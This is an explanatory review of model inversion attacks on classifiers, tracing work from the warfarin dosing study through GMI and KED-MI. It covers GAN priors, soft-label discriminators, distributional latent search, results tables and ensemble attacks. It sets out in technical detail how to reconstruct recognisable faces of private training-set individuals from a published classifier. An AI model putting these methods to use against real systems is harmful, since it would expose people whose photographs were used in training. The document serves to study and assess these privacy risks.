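# Model inversion attacks that use public images and a classifier's soft labels

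## What a model inversion attack is and how public images help it

A model inversion attack uses a trained machine-learning model to reconstruct what its training data look like. Face recognition is the standard example. A company trains a classifier on private photographs of a thousand people, then publishes the classifier or lets outsiders send pictures to it. An attacker who has never had the photographs picks one of those people and uses the classifier to produce a face that resembles that person. *Model Inversion Attacks*, a survey by Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2024), defines the attack as recovering training data, or sensitive characteristics that the model represents, from the model and the attacker's prior knowledge. It notes that the result is usually a representative example or an attribute, and rarely the whole training set.

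Model inversion is easy to confuse with several other privacy attacks. In membership inference, the attacker already has a record and wants to know whether it was in the training set. In model stealing, the attacker wants a working copy of the model, not the data. Gradient inversion reconstructs inputs from the gradients that participants exchange when they train a model together. In model inversion, the attacker may have only a trained model and a label for the victim, such as "person 412".

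Suppose a classifier T is trained on 30,000 photographs of 1,000 people. Each photograph is 64 by 64 pixels in three colours, which makes it a list of 12,288 numbers. For any such image x, T returns 1,000 probabilities that add up to one, and T_k(x) is the probability for person k. The whole list of probabilities is the image's soft label, and the name of the top-ranked person alone is its hard label. The attacker doesn't have the 30,000 photographs, which are the private data, but can collect public data, meaning other images of the same general kind. In this example, the public data are faces from the internet, usually of entirely different people.

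What the attacker can do next depends on how the owner exposes T. With white-box access the attacker has the model's architecture and parameters, as anyone does who downloads a model from a public repository. That makes it possible to compute gradients, which give, for every pixel, the direction of change that raises T_k(x) fastest. With black-box access the attacker can only send images in and read soft labels back. With label-only access nothing but the hard label comes back. (Usage varies. Zhou and colleagues, for instance, count both of the query-only settings as black-box.)

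### From gene variants to blurred faces

The term "model inversion" comes from medicine. Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues (2014), in *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics*, studied a model that predicts how much warfarin, a blood thinner, a patient needs. The model is a linear regression on age, height, weight, race, other medication and variants of two genes. Hospitals keep the patient records confidential, but researchers publish the fitted models. They asked whether someone who has the model and knows a patient's dose and some background facts can work backwards to the patient's gene variants.

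The method is simple enough to do by hand. One of the genes, VKORC1, comes in three combinations. The attacker fills in each in turn, runs the model forward, and checks how close the predicted dose comes to the patient's real one. The attacker also weights each candidate by how common its values are in the population, then guesses the candidate with the greatest total weight. Always guessing the most common combination is right 36% of the time. The attack was up to 22 percentage points more accurate than that, and only about five points less accurate than a model the researchers trained directly to predict the gene. It was also about three points more accurate on patients in the training set than on others, so a little of what leaked was specific to those patients. For the other gene, CYP2C9, neither the attack nor the directly trained model was more accurate than guessing, because a linear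 model carries little information about that gene.

Trying every value is feasible for three gene combinations but not for a photograph. In 2015, Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart replaced the enumeration with gradient descent in *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures*. They trained three small face recognisers on greyscale photographs of 40 people, with about 10,300 pixels per photograph. The attack starts from a blank image and repeatedly adjusts all the pixels slightly to lower 1 − T_k(x), where T_k(x) is the classifier's confidence that image x shows person k, until that confidence is high.

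To test whether people could recognise the reconstructed faces, they showed each one to paid online workers along with five photographs, and asked which photograph, if any, showed the same person. For the simplest recogniser, a softmax regression with no hidden layers, the workers picked the right person up to 87% of the time, and the more skilled workers came close to 95%. Against a network with one hidden layer, the attack produced only a faint outline of the features. Against one with two hidden layers, the faces were even blurrier, but workers were still at least twice as accurate as random guessing.

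Those two networks were also the better classifiers, with error rates of 4.2% and 3.3% against 7.5% for the softmax regression. Deeper and more accurate networks turned out not to keep their training data safer, though a reader in 2015 might reasonably have concluded that they do. The research that followed is mainly about why they don't.

In the same experiments, Fredrikson and colleagues also tried the attack without the model's parameters, estimating each gradient from queries alone, which takes roughly two queries per pixel for every step. The attack still succeeded against the softmax regression in about a minute, but they estimated that recovering a single face from either of the deeper networks would take 50 to 80 days.

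### Bayes' rule divides the work in two

The warfarin attack and the face attack are both attempts at one calculation. The attacker wants p(x | k), the distribution of images x given that they show person k. Bayes' rule rewrites it:

p(x | k) = p(k | x) · p(x) / p(k)

The denominator p(k) is the same for every image, so it drops out when the attacker compares candidates:

p(x | k) ∝ p(k | x) · p(x)

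The target model T supplies p(k | x), because training fits its output T_k(x) to the probability that the label is k when the image is x. But T has no output for p(x), the probability that an image like x turns up among pictures of this kind, regardless of whose face it shows. The attacker has to get p(x) from somewhere else.

The factor p(x) can outweigh T's output. Suppose T gives a probability of 0.99 to a patch of coloured static and 0.60 to an ordinary-looking face. T's output alone favours the static. But such static practically never occurs in a collection of portraits, so its p(x) is far smaller than the face's, and the product is far larger for the face. In the warfarin study, p(x) came from the population frequencies of genes, ages and weights. The face study used almost nothing in its place, only some filters to remove noise and sharpen edges for the deepest network.

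The p(x) in the formula should strictly be the distribution of the private images. The attacker has no access to that distribution, so they learn one from public images and use that instead. *Variational Model Inversion Attacks* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2022) gives the most explicit account of this substitution, which is sound only to the extent that the public and private images resemble each other. Wang and colleagues also point out that the formula slightly changes the attacker's goal. The attacker recovers images typical of person k, with their variety of pose and expression, rather than any particular private photograph.

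### Why a search over pixels fails on deep networks

An attacker who ignores p(x) and searches only for the image with the highest T_k(x) gets meaningless patterns of pixels when the target is a deep network. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2019) showed this in *The Secret Revealer* by running the 2015 method against three deep face recognisers trained on 1,000 people. The target model classified all of the resulting images as the intended person, but a separate classifier used as a judge recognised that person in 0% of them.

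One cause is that training constrains T's outputs only on photographs of faces. Nearly every possible setting of 12,288 pixel values looks nothing like a photograph, so training leaves T's outputs there unconstrained. T also has no "none of these" output, since its 1,000 probabilities must add up to one even for static. Gradient ascent readily produces such unphotographic images. It changes thousands of pixels slightly, each in the direction that raises T_k(x), and the combined effect brings the probability close to one long before anything like a face has formed.

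Researchers call such images adversarial examples, which are inputs that a model labels with great confidence for reasons people can't see. An attacker can try to keep the search away from them with hand-made rules, such as a penalty on roughness. Zhou and colleagues observe that such rules encode little about what images mean. For example, a smoothness penalty will remove static, but it doesn't encode the fact that faces have two eyes above a nose.

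How badly the pixel search fails depends on how complex the task is. Zhang and colleagues found that it succeeded 40% of the time on handwritten digits and 14% of the time on chest X-rays, but failed completely on faces and large networks.

### Generative adversarial networks

The attacker needs a compact description of what faces look like, in a form that a search can use. A generative adversarial network, or GAN, provides one. It consists of two neural networks. The generator G takes a latent vector z, a list of random numbers much shorter than an image, and turns it into an image. The discriminator D takes an image and returns a score for how real it looks.

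Training alternates between D and G. In one step, D receives a mixture of real photographs and images from G, and training adjusts D's parameters so that the real ones score higher. The next step holds D fixed and adjusts G's parameters so that G's images score higher. At the start G produces noise, which D can distinguish from photographs by crude cues such as overall colour. Once G's images match the photographs in colour, D has to rely on subtler differences, such as the placing of the eyes, and further training reduces those too. After many thousands of rounds, G turns almost any random z into a plausible face, generally of a person who does not exist. The portraits used for training do not need labels.

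The attacker can now search over z instead of over pixels. Every candidate image is an output of G, so it is at least roughly a face, and the search can't produce the static that ruined the pixel search. Small changes in z also change the face gradually, as gradient descent requires. The images that G can produce form a thin sheet, or manifold, inside the huge space of possible images.

For this to work, the private images must lie close to the sheet that G learned from public ones, a condition Wang and colleagues call the common generator assumption. The private images can be spread over the sheet differently from the public ones. For example, if the public images were faces in general and the private ones were faces of celebrities, the celebrity faces would cluster in certain regions of the sheet, and the search could still find them there. If the private faces lie off the sheet, no choice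 of z will produce them.

### The two stages of the GMI attack

Generative model inversion (GMI), which Zhang and colleagues presented at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2020, was the first attack of this kind to work well on deep face recognisers. It assumes white-box access.

In stage one the attacker trains a GAN on public images. The main objective is the Wasserstein loss, which is standard in the GAN literature:

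min over G, max over D of E_x[D(x)] − E_z[D(G(z))]

Here E_x is an average over public images and E_z is an average over random latent vectors, so the expression is the gap between the average scores of real and generated images. Training adjusts D to widen this gap and G to narrow it. The name comes from a measure of the distance between two distributions, which is roughly how much probability one would have to move, and how far, to turn one into the other. D's score can be any number, not just a probability, so G still gets a useful gradient when D easily separates real from generated images.

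Zhang and colleagues added a term of their own, the diversity loss. Let F be the part of the target model that converts an image into internal features, before the last step that converts features into probabilities. Then

L_div(G) = average over pairs z1, z2 of ‖F(G(z1)) − F(G(z2))‖ / ‖z1 − z2‖

The numerator is the distance between two generated images in T's feature space, and the denominator is the distance between the latent vectors they came from. Training makes this ratio large so that T's outputs can guide a search over z. If every z produced an image with the same features, T would give all the images the same probabilities, and the search could not use them to choose between latent vectors. The full objective for stage one is the Wasserstein loss minus a multiple of the diversity loss.

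In stage two the attacker freezes G, D and T, picks a person k, and looks for the latent vector that minimises

L_prior(z) + λ · L_id(z)

where

L_prior(z) = −D(G(z)) and L_id(z) = −log T_k(G(z))

The prior loss is low when D scores the generated image as realistic. The identity loss is low when T gives the image a high probability of being person k. The number λ sets the relative weight of the two losses. Since all three networks are differentiable, the attacker can calculate how each coordinate of z affects both losses through the image, and adjust z to reduce the total loss. This search can get stuck at a poor solution, so Zhang and colleagues started it from several random points and kept the result with the lowest identity loss.

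This is Bayes' rule again in logarithmic form, since maximising p(k | x) · p(x) is the same as minimising −log p(k | x) − log p(x). The identity loss is the first term, with T_k in place of the true probability. The prior loss is only a rough substitute for the second term. It uses D's score because a GAN produces samples but no numerical value for p(x). The picture stays realistic mainly because x must be an output of G.

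The later analysis by Wang and colleagues makes clear what the weighting does. They write the attacker's distribution over latent vectors as

q(z) ∝ p_pub(z) · T_k(G(z))^(1/γ)

with p_pub the distribution of latent vectors used to train the GAN, and γ an adjustable number. At γ = 1 this is Bayes' rule as it stands. As γ shrinks towards zero the public prior stops mattering, and everything concentrates on the single z with the highest T_k. As γ grows without limit T stops mattering, and the attacker is left drawing random faces from the public GAN. An attacker has reason to move away from γ = 1, because the public prior is only borrowed, and because neural networks are often more confident, or less, than their accuracy justifies.

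### How Zhang and colleagues measured success

T's own output is not a reliable measure of a reconstruction's quality, since T gave top scores to meaningless patterns. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained an evaluation classifier, a separate network that names the person in a reconstruction. Only the experimenter, who has the private data, uses this classifier; the attacker does not. They started with a network pretrained on a large collection of celebrity photographs and fine-tuned it on the private identities, which it then identified correctly 96% of the time. Attack accuracy is the share of reconstructions that the evaluation classifier assigns to the intended person. Top-5 attack accuracy is the share for which the intended person is among the classifier's five highest-ranked identities.

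Attack accuracy counts each image as either a success or a failure, so researchers usually report a distance as well. The nearest-neighbour feature distance uses the internal features that the evaluation classifier computes just before its final layer. It is the straight-line distance between the reconstruction's features and those of the closest private photograph of the intended person. A lower distance is better for the attacker. Researchers compare features rather than pixels because a face that has shifted or tilted slightly differs from the original in nearly every pixel but still reveals who the person is. The distances depend on the network that computes the features, so they are only useful for comparing attacks within one experiment.

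A third measure, the Fréchet Inception Distance or FID, applies to sets of images and not to single ones. The experimenter passes a set of real images and a set of generated ones through a standard image network called Inception, and summarises the features of each set by their mean μ and covariance Σ. The distance is then

FID = ‖μ1 − μ2‖² + Tr(Σ1 + Σ2 − 2(Σ1Σ2)^(1/2))

where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. It is low when the generated images are, as a group, about as realistic and as varied as the real ones. It takes no account of identity: a set of excellent portraits of the wrong people could score well. How far any of these numbers tracks a real loss of privacy is a matter of dispute.

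### The CelebA results

The main test used CelebA, a collection of 202,599 photographs of 10,177 celebrities. Zhang and colleagues set aside 30,000 images of 1,000 people as private data and drew the public data from the rest, so that nobody appeared in both. They trained three target models on the private data: VGG16 and ResNet-152, two widely used designs for image classifiers, and face.evoLVe, then a leading design for face recognition. They attacked each model with GMI, with the pixel search from 2015, and with a control that used the public GAN without guidance from the target model.

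| Attack accuracy (top-5 in brackets) | VGG16 | ResNet-152 | face.evoLVe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel search | 0% (0%) | 0% (1%) | 0% (1%) |
| Public data alone | 0% (0%) | 0% (0%) | 0% (0%) |
| GMI | 28% (53%) | 44% (72%) | 46% (76%) |

A random guess among 1,000 people is right 0.1% of the time, so GMI's weakest result is still hundreds of times better than chance.

The control is the most informative line in the table because it tests whether realistic faces would match the victims by chance. It produced realistic faces from the same public images as GMI but never matched the intended person, so GMI's 28% to 46% success rates must come from the target model. Against face.evoLVe, GMI's reconstructions were also about 19% closer in feature distance to the nearest private photograph than the control's were.

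The control matters even more when the attacker starts with a damaged copy of the private photograph, as in a further set of tests by Zhang and colleagues. With the centre of the face blacked out by a mask that could leave the mouth showing, GMI scored 78% to 82%, but the control scored 34% without using the target model. With a mask designed to cover all the identifying features, GMI scored 58% to 64% and the control 20%. With a blurred photograph, GMI scored 43% to 51% and the control 6%. In each case, the difference between the two scores measures what the classifier leaked.

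In the table, GMI did best against face.evoLVe, the strongest of the three recognisers, and worst against VGG16. This reverses the pattern of 2015, when the small networks gave blurrier faces as they became more accurate. Zhang and colleagues offer a theorem linking a model's predictive power to its vulnerability to inversion. The most likely explanation for the reversal is that the more accurate networks of 2015 also held the information, but the pixel search could not extract it. A more accurate model links faces to names more closely, which helps an attacker who has a decent estimate of p(x). GMI still beat the pixel search, though by less, when the public faces came from a different collection.

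These figures are historical and do not show the present level of risk. Chen, Kahla and colleagues (2020) got different results when they reran GMI on CelebA in *Knowledge-Enriched Distributional Model Inversion Attacks*, with 21% on VGG16, 32% on ResNet-152 and 31% on face.evoLVe. Part of the gap may come from the scoring, since Zhang and colleagues kept the best of several attempts by identity loss, while Chen and colleagues averaged over five. Chen and colleagues' own attack scored 72%, 81% and 81% on the same three models. In *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy*, Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026) measured 88% for a newer attack on an undefended ResNet-152. They used high-resolution faces from another collection, FaceScrub, and a different evaluation classifier, so the difference between 44% and 88% is not an exact measure of progress, though attacks have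 clearly become more successful.

### What GMI leaves unused

Chen and colleagues asked whether GMI had scored below 50% because deep networks retain limited information about their training data or because the attack wasted information. Their much higher scores on the same kinds of model suggest that GMI was wasting information. One cause is how it treats the public images.

GMI runs the target model only on images from the generator, never on the public photographs. It uses the model in the diversity loss, which spreads the generated images apart, and again in the search for a particular person. The GAN treats all the public photographs alike during training and learns faces in general, with no emphasis on the features that distinguish the 1,000 private people from one another.

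Chen and colleagues show this consequence with handwritten digits. The target model was trained on the digits 0 to 4, and the public data contained only 5 to 9. When GMI tried to reconstruct a 0, it tended to produce a 6. Its generator had been trained on many sixes and no zeros, and a target model with only five possible answers will readily classify a 6 as a 0. GMI's attack accuracy was 8% when measured with an evaluation classifier that covered all ten digits.

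Before training any generator, the attacker could have run every public image through T to get its soft label. One stranger's portrait might get a probability of 0.31 for person 412, because of the jaw and eyebrows, and close to zero for almost everyone else. Another portrait might get small probabilities for hundreds of people. This takes one query per image and is possible with both kinds of access that return soft labels. GMI doesn't use this information and gives the two portraits the same weight.

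## Labelling public images with the target model's soft labels

Knowledge-enriched distributional model inversion (KED-MI) begins by running every public image through the target model and keeping the soft labels. Chen, Jia and Qi described the attack in a 2020 first draft, *Improved Techniques for Model Inversion Attack*. Kahla joined them as a fourth author on the finished version, *Knowledge-Enriched Distributional Model Inversion Attacks*, which they presented at the computer-vision conference ICCV in 2021. Like GMI, KED-MI assumes white-box access and has two stages, but it changes both. In the first, the attacker uses the soft labels to help train the GAN. In the second, the attacker looks for a distribution of latent vectors for each person instead of a single vector.

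### What a soft label on a stranger's face contains

T's output on a stranger's face is useful, even though every class T can choose is wrong, because T gives some wrong classes more probability than others, and how much each one gets depends on what T learned from the private faces. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, made this point about classifiers in general. For example, a good classifier will rarely mistake a BMW for either a garbage truck or a carrot, but the garbage truck is a far more likely mistake. The paper used these small probabilities for distillation, which means training one network to reproduce the outputs of another.

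Take a target model with only four classes, persons 1 to 4, and a stranger's photograph x with the soft label

T(x) = (0.55, 0.30, 0.10, 0.05)

The hard label, "person 1", leaves out that person 2 is a fairly close second, with six times the probability of person 4. Another stranger with the soft label (0.55, 0.05, 0.10, 0.30) would get the same hard label, although for that face T gives person 4 six times the probability of person 2.

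The loss of detail affects any network that an attacker trains on the labels. Suppose such a network initially gives each of the four people a probability of 0.25. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, a training step changes each class's raw score in proportion to the label's value minus the network's current probability. For the soft label above, these differences are +0.30, +0.05, −0.15 and −0.20, so the scores for persons 1 and 2 rise and the other two fall. For the hard label, (1, 0, 0, 0), the differences are +0.75, −0.25, −0.25 and −0.25, so person 2's score falls as fast as person 4's.

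A soft label is a limited measure of resemblance. T's probabilities always add up to one, so they indicate which private people a stranger is closer to, but not how close. The resemblance also depends on the features T uses to tell people apart, which could include glasses or a hairstyle as well as the shape of the face.

Behrens and Zdeborová (2025), in *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, tested whether soft labels carry anything specific to the training set or only general knowledge of the task. They gave random points in a plane random labels from three classes, so that general knowledge couldn't help, and trained a network until it had memorised them all. They then trained a second network on 60% of the points and tested it on the remaining 40%. It was right about 30% of the time, which is chance level, when trained with only the class names, and about 50% of the time when trained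 with the first network's soft labels.

In a larger experiment, Behrens and Zdeborová trained a small transformer to memorise 3,830 sums in arithmetic modulo 113, stopping before it learned the general rule. A second transformer, trained on the first one's soft labels for enough of those sums, got all the other memorised sums right, but did no better than the first on sums that neither had been trained on. The effect depended strongly on temperature, the number that divides the raw scores before they are converted into probabilities. Raising the temperature makes a soft label more even, while lowering it far enough makes it almost a hard label. The second transformer recovered the memorised sums at a temperature of 10, but at 0.1 its performance was unrelated to the first one's.

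Soft labels can leak memorised facts about other examples, but these networks are tiny, and their soft labels came from inputs in the memorised set, which someone attacking a face recogniser doesn't have. It is unclear how much an attacker could learn this way with only strangers' faces.

### A discriminator with K + 1 outputs

KED-MI feeds the soft labels into the discriminator. D no longer returns a single score, as in GMI, but is a classifier with K + 1 outputs, where K is the number of private classes. The first K outputs stand for the same people as T's outputs do, and the last one stands for "generated". The probability that an image is real is whatever the last output leaves over:

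D(x) = 1 − p_D(K+1 | x)

With four private people, D might return (0.44, 0.24, 0.08, 0.04, 0.20). The first four values sum to 0.80, which is the probability D assigns to the image being a real photograph. Dividing each of them by 0.80 gives 0.55, 0.30, 0.10 and 0.05, which match the soft label in the example.

The design comes from *Improved Techniques for Training GANs* (Salimans, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2016), which uses it for semi-supervised learning, where a few images have correct labels and most have none. The KED-MI attacker has no correct labels, because no public image shows a private person, so the attacker gives every public image a soft label from T instead.

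D's training minimises the sum of two losses. The supervised loss is

L_sup = −E_x Σ_k T_k(x) · log p_D(k | x)

where E_x is an average over public images and the sum runs over the K people. It is the cross-entropy between T's soft label and D's output. Leaving the "generated" output aside, the photograph in the example contributes 1.07 to this loss if D reproduces T(x) exactly, and no other output gives a lower value. If D gives all four people 0.25, the photograph contributes 1.39. If D gives person 1 a probability of 0.97 and the others 0.01 each, it contributes 2.09. A discriminator that copied the hard label with near certainty would therefore do worse than one that made no distinction between the four.

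The other loss is the ordinary GAN objective:

L_real = −E_x log D(x) − E_z log(1 − D(G(z)))

It is low when D gives public photographs a high probability of being real and G's images a low one.

The two tasks share almost the whole network. Salimans and colleagues point out that the raw score for "generated" can be fixed at zero without loss. If Z is the sum of exp(l_k) over the raw scores l_k of the K people, then D(x) = Z / (Z + 1). The overall size of the K scores determines D(x), the probability that the image is real, and their relative sizes determine which person it resembles. D's earlier layers must therefore compute features that serve both tasks.

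### How the labels reach the generator

G itself receives no soft labels. Apart from an entropy term, its loss is

L_G = ‖E_x f(x) − E_z f(G(z))‖²

where f(x) is the list of activations in one of D's intermediate layers. To calculate it, the attacker passes a batch of public photographs through D and averages the activations, does the same with a batch of generated images, and takes the squared distance between the two averages. Salimans and colleagues call this feature matching. They introduced it because a generator that trains directly against D's final verdict tends to overfit to the current state of D, which makes training unstable.

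Neither T nor any person's label appears in this formula, so class information can enter only through f. Imagine that one of the activations tracks the width of the jaw. An ordinary discriminator might have no such feature, if G's jaws already looked real enough. But if T separates the private people partly by their jaws, D needs the feature to predict T's soft labels. Once D has it, any difference between the average jaw in the photographs and the average jaw in G's images adds to G's loss. (Real activations seldom have such a tidy meaning.)

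Salimans and colleagues saw something similar with true labels. Human judges rated the generated images as better when the discriminator also had to classify. They suggest that classifying steers D's features towards the ones people use to recognise objects. Chen and colleagues extend the argument to T. They argue that features that help to predict T's classes are likely to be present in the private photographs too, so a generator that reproduces them accurately should produce images more like the private data.

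The soft labels influence the generator G indirectly, through the features D learns. A generator that reproduced the public photographs perfectly would have a feature-matching loss of zero whatever features D used, with or without soft labels. The labels can help only because real generators are imperfect, and they affect which imperfections the training corrects. Feature matching always trains G to match the average features of the public images, so the entropy term is needed to move G towards the private ones.

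G is also still a single generator for all K people, with no input that selects a person. A successor, *Pseudo Label-Guided Model Inversion Attack via Conditional Generative Adversarial Network* (2023), adds such an input and trains the generator with pseudo-labels.

### Searching for a distribution instead of a point

For person k, GMI's second stage searches for a single latent vector, whereas KED-MI's second stage searches for a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) of latent vectors. KED-MI adjusts the distribution's mean μ and spread σ until images from the whole distribution look real and score highly on T_k. Chen and colleagues call this distributional recovery.

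The obstacle is that a random draw has no derivative. If the attacker draws z from a Gaussian and it comes out as 2.6, the draw by itself gives no indication of how z would have changed with a slightly different μ. The reparameterisation trick, a standard device in generative modelling, solves this by separating out the randomness. The attacker draws ε from a fixed Gaussian with mean 0 and spread 1, then calculates

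z = μ + σ · ε

With μ = 2, σ = 0.5 and ε = 1.2, z is 2.6. Raising μ by 0.01 raises z by 0.01, and raising σ by 0.01 raises z by 0.012. The attacker can now trace the loss back through the image and z to both μ and σ, and improve them by gradient descent. In practice, the same calculation applies to each of z's many coordinates.

The losses are those of GMI, averaged over L draws:

L_prior = −(1/L) Σ_l log D(G(μ + σ · ε_l))

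L_id = −(1/L) Σ_l log T_k(G(μ + σ · ε_l))

The attacker minimises L_prior + λ · L_id, with G, D and T all fixed.

The logarithm in the identity loss matters, although Chen and colleagues leave it out of one of their equations. Suppose one distribution produces four images with T_k values of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.001, and another produces four images with values of 0.6. The first has a better average probability, 0.675 against 0.6, but a much worse average of −log T_k, 1.81 against 0.51. Because the logarithm heavily penalises a single bad image, the search favours regions where nearly every latent vector gives a face that T assigns to the right person.

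Once the attacker has fitted the distribution, each further image takes very little time. In the 2020 draft, the fit took about 200 seconds per person and each image after that took 0.3 seconds, while GMI needed about 180 seconds for every reconstruction.

Chen and colleagues present distributional recovery as a way to model the private data distribution, meaning the variety of photographs of a person, but no term in their loss rewards variety. The loss is an average over a distribution of z, and an average can't be lower than the lowest value in it, so the loss is smallest when σ shrinks to zero and all the probability sits on the single best z. In practice σ may not reach zero, because Chen and colleagues start from a wide distribution and stop after a fixed number of steps. Wang and colleagues' variational attack does reward variety, through a penalty for departing from the latent distribution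 on which the GAN was trained.

The more likely benefit is a better search. A broad region of convincing faces raises the average of T_k over a neighbourhood much more than a narrow spot where T_k happens to be high, as with an adversarial example.

Labelling the public images takes only soft labels, but the search needs gradients through T. Even an attacker who holds the whole model may have trouble getting these gradients if the model is quantised, meaning that it stores and processes numbers in a coarse format to save memory. *On the Relationship between Model Quantization and Model Inversion Attacks* (2026) notes that quantised models round their values, and that rounding has a derivative of zero almost everywhere.

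### Results on CelebA

Chen and colleagues repeated Zhang and colleagues' CelebA test on the same three kinds of model. They used 30,000 photographs as public data and reran GMI for comparison.

| Attack accuracy | face.evoLVe | ResNet-152 | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GMI, as published by Zhang and colleagues | 46% | 44% | 28% |
| GMI, rerun by Chen and colleagues | 31% | 32% | 21% |
| KED-MI | 81% | 81% | 72% |

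KED-MI leads the rerun of GMI by 49 to 51 points. It leads the figures that Zhang and colleagues published, which were scored more generously, by 35 to 44 points. In the draft, top-5 attack accuracy was 92% to 96% for KED-MI and 43% to 57% for the rerun.

The evaluation classifier in these tests also has the face.evoLVe design, so it is similar to the target network in the first column. This similarity can't explain much, since KED-MI does equally well against ResNet-152.

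Nguyen, Chandrasegaran and colleagues (2023) reproduced the result in *Re-thinking Model Inversion Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks*. They ran both attacks from the public code and measured attack accuracies of 74% to 81% for KED-MI and 19% to 31% for GMI. KED-MI's reconstructions were also 22% to 25% closer than GMI's in feature distance to the nearest private photograph. In the 2020 draft, the improvement on this measure was less than 1%.

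The evidence is less consistent outside face recognition. On chest X-rays, the draft reports 47% for KED-MI and 21% for GMI. But Zhang and colleagues had reported 71% for GMI on X-rays, also with seven private classes and 10,000 images each for the private and public sets. If their figure is the fairer one, KED-MI did worse than its predecessor on X-rays. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images of animals and vehicles, KED-MI scored 96% and GMI 56%, and Nguyen and colleagues later found a similar gap.

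### How much of the gain comes from soft labels

Chen and colleagues tested the parts of the attack separately on VGG16. Without the entropy term, the results were:

| Attack accuracy on VGG16 | Search for one latent vector | Distributional recovery |
|---|---|---|
| GAN without soft labels | 21% (GMI) | 47% |
| GAN with soft labels | 35% | 62% |

Soft labels add 14 or 15 points, and the search, distributional recovery, adds 26 or 27. The two gains are almost independent. The entropy term brings the complete attack to 72%.

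The labels may not account for all of the 14 points, either, because GMI trains its GAN with the Wasserstein and diversity losses, while KED-MI uses feature matching. The ablation doesn't test feature matching with an unlabelled discriminator, which would separate the effect of the labels from that of the losses.

Nguyen and colleagues give another reason for caution, arguing that GMI and KED-MI share a flaw in the identity loss. The loss, −log T_k(x), depends on person k's raw score relative to everyone else's, so it can fall because k's score rises or because the other scores drop. A reconstruction can therefore achieve a low loss by looking unlike the other 999 people, without looking much like person k. Nguyen and colleagues instead maximise k's raw score directly, with a penalty that stops the search from simply inflating all the features.

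Their other change addresses reconstructions that overfit to one network. They took 1,500 KED-MI reconstructions made from a ResNet-152 and ran them through a VGG16 trained on the same private identities. For about 27% of the images, the identity loss was low on the ResNet-152 but high on the VGG16. An attacker has no second network trained on the private data, so Nguyen and colleagues used distillation to train three substitutes on public images to reproduce T's outputs. They then searched for images with a low identity loss on T and the three substitutes together. This change also uses T's outputs on strangers' faces, but it does not alter the GAN.

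| Attack accuracy | ResNet-152 | face.evoLVe | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GMI | 31% | 27% | 19% |
| GMI with the new identity loss | 79% | 62% | 70% |
| GMI with distilled copies | 61% | 74% | 52% |
| KED-MI | 81% | 81% | 74% |
| KED-MI with the new identity loss | 92% | 93% | 89% |
| KED-MI with distilled copies | 85% | 85% | 82% |

On ResNet-152, the new identity loss alone brings GMI almost level with the original KED-MI, and this loss doesn't use soft labels on public images. So a good part of KED-MI's lead in 2020 came from a weakness in GMI's search that had little to do with labelling. When both attacks use the new loss, KED-MI is still 14 to 31 points ahead, though that margin includes the effect of distributional recovery.

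The distilled copies are better evidence for the value of soft labels. They add 31 to 47 points to GMI, which otherwise ignores T's outputs on the public photographs, but only 4 to 8 points to KED-MI, whose GAN has already used those outputs. Some of the difference is because KED-MI has less room to improve, but we would also expect it if the copies and KED-MI's GAN draw on much the same information.

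### Drawing a digit that the public data lack

The test with handwritten digits shows most clearly what soft labels can add. With only the digits 5 to 9 as public data, GMI produced a 6 for a 0, while KED-MI produced a recognisable 0. KED-MI's attack accuracy over the five private digits was 68%, against GMI's 8%.

KED-MI has no zeros to copy, so it must build one from parts of other digits. Sixes and nines contain a closed loop, and T presumably gives them a higher probability of being a 0 than it gives a 7. To predict those labels, D needs a feature for closed loops, and G then has to draw loops correctly. That would make it easier for the search to reach a figure that consists only of a loop. This mechanism is a guess, and even in KED-MI, T's outputs don't rule out a 6.

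An older experiment makes it less surprising that labels on other digits hold enough information. Hinton and colleagues distilled a large digit classifier into a smaller one, using transfer images with every 3 removed. After they corrected one parameter, the smaller network's bias for the digit 3, it recognised 98.6% of the threes in the test set. When they used only sevens and eights for the transfer and corrected the biases for those two digits, the smaller network misclassified just 13.2% of the whole test set. However, the original classifier had trained on all ten digits, and recognising a 3 is easier than generating an image of one.

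The exact scores in the digit test deserve little weight. KED-MI scored 56% in the 2020 draft, 68% in the final paper and 46% when Nguyen and colleagues repeated the test, with a standard deviation of about 15 points. GMI scored 0% in the draft and 8% in both later versions. Zhang and colleagues had reported 80% for GMI on digits, but they reversed the split (5 to 9 private, 0 to 4 public) and added public images made by blending existing ones. The blended digits may well have supplied some of the missing shapes. KED-MI beats GMI in every run that uses the plain public images, but the margin varies a good deal.

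Nguyen and colleagues' distilled copies also raise GMI, whose GAN uses no soft labels, from 8% to 66% on this test, and KED-MI from 46% to 75%. The new identity loss, which was so effective on faces, adds only 7 points to GMI and 9 to KED-MI. T's outputs on the public data seem to matter more than the form of the loss when those data contain none of the right shapes.

### Attacking several models trained on the same private data

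Companies often train more than one model on the same photographs, for instance when they update a product. Chen and colleagues extended KED-MI to this case. Each model assigns a soft label to every public image, and D's supervised loss is a weighted average of the cross-entropies. This is the same as training D on the weighted average of the soft labels. If one model labels a stranger's photo (0.55, 0.30, 0.10, 0.05) and another labels it (0.35, 0.20, 0.40, 0.05), then with equal weights D trains on (0.45, 0.25, 0.25, 0.05).

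In stage two the identity loss is likewise an average of −log T_k over the models. Because of the logarithm, a very low probability from any one model raises the loss sharply. An image with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.01 on three models has an average probability of 0.60, but its loss is the same as if all three had given it 0.20. The loss is therefore high for an image that exploits a quirk of one network, but it can be low for a face that really resembles the person. With three target models, attack accuracy on CelebA reached 95%, compared with 81% for the best single model.

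In *Reconstructing Training Data from Diverse ML Models by Ensemble Inversion*, Wang and Kurz (2021) studied the same situation with a different attack. They trained five face classifiers on 100 people each, with ten people common to all five, and tried to reconstruct those ten. Attack accuracy was 68% with one classifier and 89% with five. The five-model attack also used two extra losses, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of having more models.

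Their digit experiments do isolate the effect of extra models, which helped most when the attacker had no public images. In the basic version of the attack, which uses none, accuracy rose from 21% with one model to 52% with two and 80% with four. With handwritten letters as public data, accuracy was already 80% with one model and rose only to 83% with four.

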